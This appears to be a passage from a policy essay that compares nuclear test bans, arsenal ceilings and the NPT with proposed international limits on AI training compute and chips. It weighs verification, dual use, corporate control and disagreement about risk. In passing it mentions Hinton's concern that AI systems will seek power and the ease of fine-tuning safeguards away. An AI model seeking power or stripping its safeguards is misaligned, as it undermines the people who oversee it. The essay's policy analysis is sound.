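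Brookings proposes replacing ceilings with looser measures: data exchanges, statements about planned forces, and political benchmarks that discourage large increases without forbidding all growth. It also wants governments to renew their commitment not to resume nuclear tests, building on the norm that the 1996 treaty established. It favors this norm even though the 1996 treaty never entered into force and New START did. This suggests that a rule against an event may survive a change in the balance of power better than a ceiling, because "no tests" means the same thing for two states or nine, whereas a limit of 1,550 warheads does not.

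### Whether a flawed treaty is still a precedent

Scher and colleagues can answer most of this, since they treat a precedent as proof that a plan "can be effectuated", not that it will work. On this view, the growth in warheads under SALT I and the lapse of New START don't matter. Two hostile governments negotiated a written numerical limit and mostly kept to it, which shows that such an agreement is possible.

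The nuclear record is enough to rebut the flat claim that rivals can never bind themselves, and even its failures are useful evidence. As far as most seismologists can tell, the superpowers respected the 150-kiloton limit on tests for fourteen years before it was binding. They also negotiated three test bans and at least six arsenal ceilings over four decades, through the invasion of Afghanistan and several changes of leadership.

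Scher and colleagues say earlier agreements show that "similar mechanisms are politically and practically feasible", but feasibility depends on what the parties had to give up. The 1963 treaty let them test underground. The 1974 cap still allowed tests of the smaller warheads they increasingly wanted, and SALT I did not limit the multiple warheads they were about to deploy. Governments could agree to these limits partly because the limits avoided what mattered most to them. The treaties are therefore good evidence that rivals can reach agreements, but much weaker evidence that they would accept limits on the things they care about most.

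MIRI's draft is aimed squarely at the important thing, the large runs that the leading companies are now competing to carry out.

The naval treaty, the INF Treaty and START I are better precedents for a painful limit, because they made governments destroy or retire weapons they had paid for. Scher and colleagues use the naval treaty and START I for this purpose, so their choice of precedents is sound on the hardest question, but they leave out the timing. The naval powers signed when they were tired of war and short of money, and the INF and START I cuts came as the Soviet Union was reforming and then collapsing. In each case at least one party badly wanted relief from the cost of competing. Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace AI development, and Altman's agreement with it, might be an early sign of the same wish among the companies, but neither the American nor the Chinese government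 has shown much sign of it yet.

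## Are AI and nuclear weapons too different for either precedent to apply?

Even a treaty that every party kept would be a poor guide to AI if it worked for reasons that do not apply to AI. Hatz lists the differences that critics usually raise: AI has uses across the economy, it exists as software that is hard to detect, companies lead its development, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably.

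These critics mostly have the IAEA and the NPT in mind. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) argues that the differences outweigh the similarities, and that governments should regulate how states and companies behave instead of trying to lock down AI development. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the security scholars Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, criticizes the IAEA model directly. Eoin McNamara's FIIA paper takes a middle position, arguing that the debate is sometimes "too narrow or overly selective" and that a wider look at arms control turns up valuable parallels as well as irrelevant ones. None of the three compares a training cap with a test ban or a chip limit with an arsenal ceiling. Some of their objections are stronger against those comparisons than against the NPT, and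 others are much weaker.

### Copies, and the missing blast

To help another country get nuclear weapons, a state has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across borders, and Klyman and Piliero point out that intelligence agencies watch for this. Once a developer openly releases an AI model, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. FIIA makes a related point about stigma. The NPT stigmatizes governments that seek the bomb, but the difficulty of making a sophisticated bomb also holds them back. Many AI systems are easy to reproduce once somebody else has paid to invent them, so efforts to limit dangerous AI would have to rely more on stigma.

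AI models can be copied, which weakens the comparison with test bans. A spy who stole the results of a nuclear test would still have needed plutonium and a factory to build a weapon, but if a developer breaks a training cap and the model leaks, anyone with enough chips to run it gets the full benefit. A training cap therefore has to stop small violators that a test ban could have ignored.

The same argument is also a reason to have a cap. Klyman and Piliero concede that governments can control compute and, by restricting it, limit who builds the most advanced models. They write that once those models exist, preventing misuse or spread is "next to impossible". If they are right, the best time to intervene is before training, when a training cap applies. They do not draw this conclusion, and suggest only that states could notify one another when large training runs begin.

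A training run also gives off no signal like that of an explosion. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a broader point in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard. INF Treaty inspectors, for example, used a sensor that told banned missiles from permitted ones by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens. Researchers are studying what goes on inside these systems, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

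This is a serious problem for any treaty that would ban "dangerous" models. It matters less for a cap on training compute, measured in FLOP, because the number of operations a group of chips has performed is a physical quantity that instruments or records at the site could in principle establish. But nobody could read those instruments from another country, so a cap would need people or devices on site, which the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on in 1963.

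### Chips that also do ordinary work

Civilian nuclear power does not require enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, the two processes that make material for bombs. Klyman and Piliero explain that the United States relies on this distinction in agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. They find no such dividing line in AI, since the same system that helps a chemist find a new drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas most uses of AI will probably be commercial.

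The same problem came up for arsenal ceilings in the discussion of Greenblatt's idea of destroying chips. The negotiators of those ceilings never had to protect an industry while limiting a weapon. This is the clearest way the ceilings fit AI worse than the NPT, which at least allows peaceful use under inspection.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, and outsiders can observe its infrastructure. But military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and deeply integrated, so inspections close enough to catch a violation would also reveal a country's military and economic secrets.

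Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. They expect companies to join because governments would pay more for compliant products and could shut others out of their markets.

A compute limit avoids part of the dead zone because it can apply to every chip or training run, whatever its purpose, so nobody has to tell a military system from a civilian one. The 1963 treaty similarly covered peaceful nuclear explosions as well as weapons tests. But such a limit doesn't address integration, because inspectors would still be entering buildings where the same machines might serve a bank, a hospital and an army.

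### Companies, cartels and the value of one more chip

According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Governments keep nuclear weapons "under lock and key", as FIIA puts it, but have much less control over the companies that build AI. McNamara adds that strict safety rules are unattractive to Washington because the United States could lose its lead. McNamara also argues that the experts who advise on AI are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists were when they worked on government programmes.

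Private ownership of AI is more of a political obstacle than a legal one. The 1963 and 1996 test bans both oblige a government to prevent nuclear explosions by anyone under its jurisdiction, and the Outer Space Treaty, which Klyman and Piliero recommend as a model, makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A training cap could use the same wording. The politics are harder, particularly for a chip ceiling. A president could order the air force to scrap its bombers, but a government that agreed to scrap chips would have to take them from companies that could sue, lobby and demand compensation.

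Kahn and Horowitz base much of their case on what they call excludability. They describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel for nuclear materials, and a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. In AI, chips come closest to meeting that condition, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. Even so, smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, and export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own. AI Frontiers concludes that chip controls can delay the technology's spread but cannot prevent it.

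That is a good argument against Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which depends on withholding chips from outsiders, but a weak one against a comparison with SALT or START. The United States negotiated limits on missiles partly because it could not stop the Soviet Union from building them. If China learned to make chips as good as NVIDIA's, an export cartel would lose its power, while a ceiling that bound both countries would become more relevant. Smuggling would still be a problem for a ceiling because it makes each side's declared total less reliable.

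Kahn and Horowitz also argue against the non-proliferation model on the grounds that AI has a different kind of strategic value. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude old bomb transforms its position. AI is more like engines or electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform. This difference may be more damaging to the comparison with arsenal ceilings. Once a superpower could reliably destroy its opponent in retaliation, another hundred warheads added little, so it could safely trade them away. Klyman and Piliero say that AI's advantages, unlike those of nuclear weapons, "don't plateau". If another hundred thousand chips are always useful, there is no level at which two governments would both feel that they had enough.

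Continuous value also helps a chip ceiling, because a state that exceeded the limit by 5% would gain roughly a 5% advantage in compute, which its rival might tolerate. That reassurance disappears if a small lead can produce a decisive breakthrough. AI Frontiers grants that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept "ambiguous and unproven". For Scher and colleagues, superintelligence is the reason for having limits at all. Much of the disagreement over nuclear precedents is therefore about superintelligence.

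### Disagreement about the danger

According to AI Frontiers, the policies that restrain nuclear weapons depend on a historically unique global consensus about the danger. No such consensus exists for AI. FIIA cites opposing views of AI's danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to talk more openly about AI's risks, fears that AI systems will seek power because power makes almost any task easier. Afina and Lewis argue that a malfunction in AI running national infrastructure might be a serious problem but would not threaten human existence. They do not dispute the nuclear record, and call the IAEA's inspections "extraordinarily successful", apart from Iraq in the late 1980s.

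By September 2026 the disagreement had reached the UN Security Council. Common Dreams' *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems* reports that Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could put all of humanity at risk, and that Donald Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as "a hoax". Arms Control Today reports that diplomats at the NPT review conference in May had removed every reference to AI from their draft text.

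This disagreement weakens both the test-ban and arsenal comparisons, because a numerical limit has to be justified by a particular danger. MIRI sets its proposed cap at 10^24 FLOP because it fears superintelligence. A government that worries mainly about terrorists might prefer controls on who can use certain models, and Arms Control Today leans that way. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue that AI fits poorly with treaties on things that states can define, limit and monitor, because its most important effects may come through the systems it changes. They think the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and what decisions it influences. If they are right, limits on training run size and chip numbers would miss most of the problem, no matter how well the nuclear limits worked.

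Governments can still make agreements without agreeing on the worst case. Daley describes his scheme for declaring training runs as "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", since it requires only that both sides dislike being surprised. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to something weaker still. Common Dreams notes that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a communication channel and a dialogue about AI, although Trump sees no danger that calls for regulation. But a dialogue requires giving up almost nothing compared with a training cap, and the less the parties agree about the danger, the less they will concede to reduce it.

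FIIA suggests another way to start, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), in which one power voluntarily takes a step to reduce risk and keeps urging the others to match it. McNamara does not connect this with nuclear testing, but the 1963 ban is a good example. In June of that year Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and the treaty followed within two months. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely power to try GRIT on AI, partly because a slower race would help it keep up. That motive would also make the gesture less persuasive. Kennedy made his offer while the United States was ahead, but the United States and China have little reason to match restraint from a competitor that is behind.

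### What an analogy can do without close likeness

Hatz accepts most of the differences but denies that they settle whether the precedents apply. In the works she reviewed, she finds three uses for nuclear history besides copying its institutions, which many critics assume is why people study it.

Theories of deterrence and stability give researchers precise terms for describing AI competition, including where it differs from the nuclear case. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate AI alone. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race, and found that investing in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

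Nuclear history also supplies warnings. Rival countries are likely to reject an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite strict secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this as a reason not to postpone AI safety work until the last moment, since a leading developer's secrets may leak before it can use its lead. In Hatz's view, differences between the technologies can make warnings more informative, because finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

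The remaining use of nuclear precedents is to widen the range of proposals that people take seriously. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control, and an official American report proposed an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Neither idea succeeded, but both make it easier to discuss an international monopoly on computing power.

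Hatz's argument is sound, but it defends the study of nuclear history better than it defends particular citations of it. She says that transferring a policy directly would require close similarity between the two cases, and MIRI's draft copies specific provisions. Her three uses would also hold if every proposed compute limit were a bad idea. A failed plan from 1946 can legitimise a bold proposal without making it more likely to succeed. Her review covers works that drew lessons from the nuclear case, so it was likely to find people who thought the comparison useful. She also relays two cautions about method, that history has no control group and that the nuclear age happened only once.

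Fujimoto and Benz, who write about military AI, keep the nuclear comparison despite the differences. They think that the stakes are comparable, that nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and that AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. That record is a strong reason to start with nuclear history. But the sceptics dispute that the stakes are comparable, and shared intuitions make the analogy easy to communicate without making it more accurate.

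### Whether counting was ever the easy part

An essay in IPG-Journal, a German magazine on international politics, responds to these objections. It is about AI weapons, but most of its argument also applies to limits on compute. Its author thinks the main obstacle to AI arms control is a lack of political will.

Sceptics say that nobody can verify algorithms and data because they have no physical form. An IPG-Journal essay replies that nuclear weapons are not easy to verify either, even though inspectors can touch and count them. Many people doubted that anyone could credibly verify limits on them. New START's inspections took decades of negotiation and trust-building, and even then the United States and Russia opened only part of their arsenals. Other nuclear-armed states allow no such inspections. The essay suggests that AI inspectors could also be selective and test only the models that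 seem most likely to be dangerous.

Events since 2025 support this. The physicist Malte Göttsche, interviewed in taz's *Das gegenseitige Vertrauen ist verloren*, says that there have been no substantial inspections in Iran since the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025, although the country has enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Enriched uranium is about as easy to count as anything in arms control. He also says that the IAEA still carries out inspections in nearly every other country, so the inspection methods still work and the failures are political and limited to particular places.

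Uppsala University's comparison of arms control treaties offers some support for the same conclusion. Its researchers scored treaties on how intensive their verification was, and START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74) were among the highest. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, although biological weapons are among the most dangerous, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, scored above the average for high-risk weapons. The researchers attribute such exceptions to the politics of the negotiations. That explanation is suggestive, but it covers only treaties selected because the danger of the weapon did not predict their scores, so some other explanation was bound to fit them better.

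IPG-Journal argues that the line between civilian and military nuclear technology looks clear today because governments spent half a century drawing it, through the NPT, export controls, sanctions and sometimes force. The line is still blurred in places, as the long dispute over how far Iran may enrich uranium shows. This argument is a good reply to Klyman and Piliero, who treat the line as a property of the technology. They are partly right, since power reactors don't need bomb-grade fuel and AI has no comparable physical difference between civilian and military uses. But IPG-Journal's argument suggests that the distinctions Vaynman and Volpe want could become familiar after a few decades of enforcement. Governments may not have that long with AI, though. FIIA notes that the NPT took effect about 25 years after the first bomb.

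The essay is less convincing when it says that the red lines on nuclear weapons are also unclear. It cites the International Court of Justice, which could not decide in 1996 (the essay says 1994) whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons to defend its own survival. The judges were unsure about the law, although everyone knew what the bombs would do. The effects of AI are themselves in dispute. IPG-Journal calls the lack of consensus on which uses of AI are unacceptable the biggest problem, and compares the present to the years before 1945, when great powers were competing over a technology whose final form nobody knew.

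Political will also depends partly on technical difficulty. The essay says that Huawei opened its source code for testing in Brussels while trying to enter the British 5G market, and many European governments still rejected its equipment, which shows that transparency may not create trust. But Coe and Vaynman's model implies that governments are also less willing to accept checks that expose more. If checks on compute would expose a lot, weak political will may partly reflect the differences that the critics list.

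### How much likeness each use needs

SALT I and the 1963 test ban both show that rivals sometimes accept written limits on something they value, and the differences between AI and nuclear weapons don't change that. For either treaty to show that a limit on compute would hold, the two agreements would have to be similar in what the parties give up by complying, how soon they notice cheating, and what a cheat gains. AI looks worse on all three. Companies would lose a growing business, a hidden training run could finish before anyone found it, and the resulting model could be copied or, in MIRI's view, could be catastrophic. The critics are therefore right that neither test bans nor arsenal ceilings show that a compute limit would hold.

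A drafter can borrow a rule from a nuclear treaty if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that matter to that rule. START I's rule on when a missile begins to count toward the treaty's limits would suit chips, even those later used in a hospital, but its protection for satellite monitoring would suit only large data centres. The general claim that AI is different therefore cannot settle whether either rule applies.

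The critics borrow designs too:

| Source | Model offered for AI | What it would govern |
|---|---|---|
| Klyman and Piliero | Incidents at Sea Agreement, Outer Space Treaty, 2015 American–Chinese pledge on cyber theft | Behaviour of states and their companies |
| AI Frontiers | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Telecommunication Union, Law of the Sea, US Food and Drug Administration | Safe use of widely available technology |
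| Vaynman and Volpe | A cartel of states and companies | Standards that mark out military systems |
| Arms Control Today | The 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering; the Pugwash meetings of scientists | Choices by laboratories and governments before a crisis |

Klyman and Piliero prefer limits on behaviour because these last longer as technology changes. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, restrains how warships manoeuvre near each other but not what they carry. However, their alternatives also differ from AI. When two warships nearly collide, both crews know it, whereas only one side knows about a secret training run. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Aviation standards have a different advantage, since every airline wants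 its planes to be able to land abroad. None of these examples requires a government to give up a capability it badly wants, as a training cap would.

Warnings drawn from nuclear precedents require the least similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, but they still require some. Daley calls his comparison "methodological, not strategic". He uses the 1963 test ban to draw up questions for negotiators, without assuming that the United States and China are in the position of the Cold War superpowers. His warning assumes only that AI inspections, like nuclear ones, would expose secrets.

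Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose a treaty, argue that applying count-and-cap rules to AI is a category error, and also that Soviet conduct under arms control shows what to expect from China. The second claim can hold even if the first is true, because it concerns how governments behave under an agreement, not what the agreement counts. But anyone who relies on it accepts that nuclear treaties offer evidence relevant to AI, and so has to consider the treaties both sides kept as well as those one side broke.
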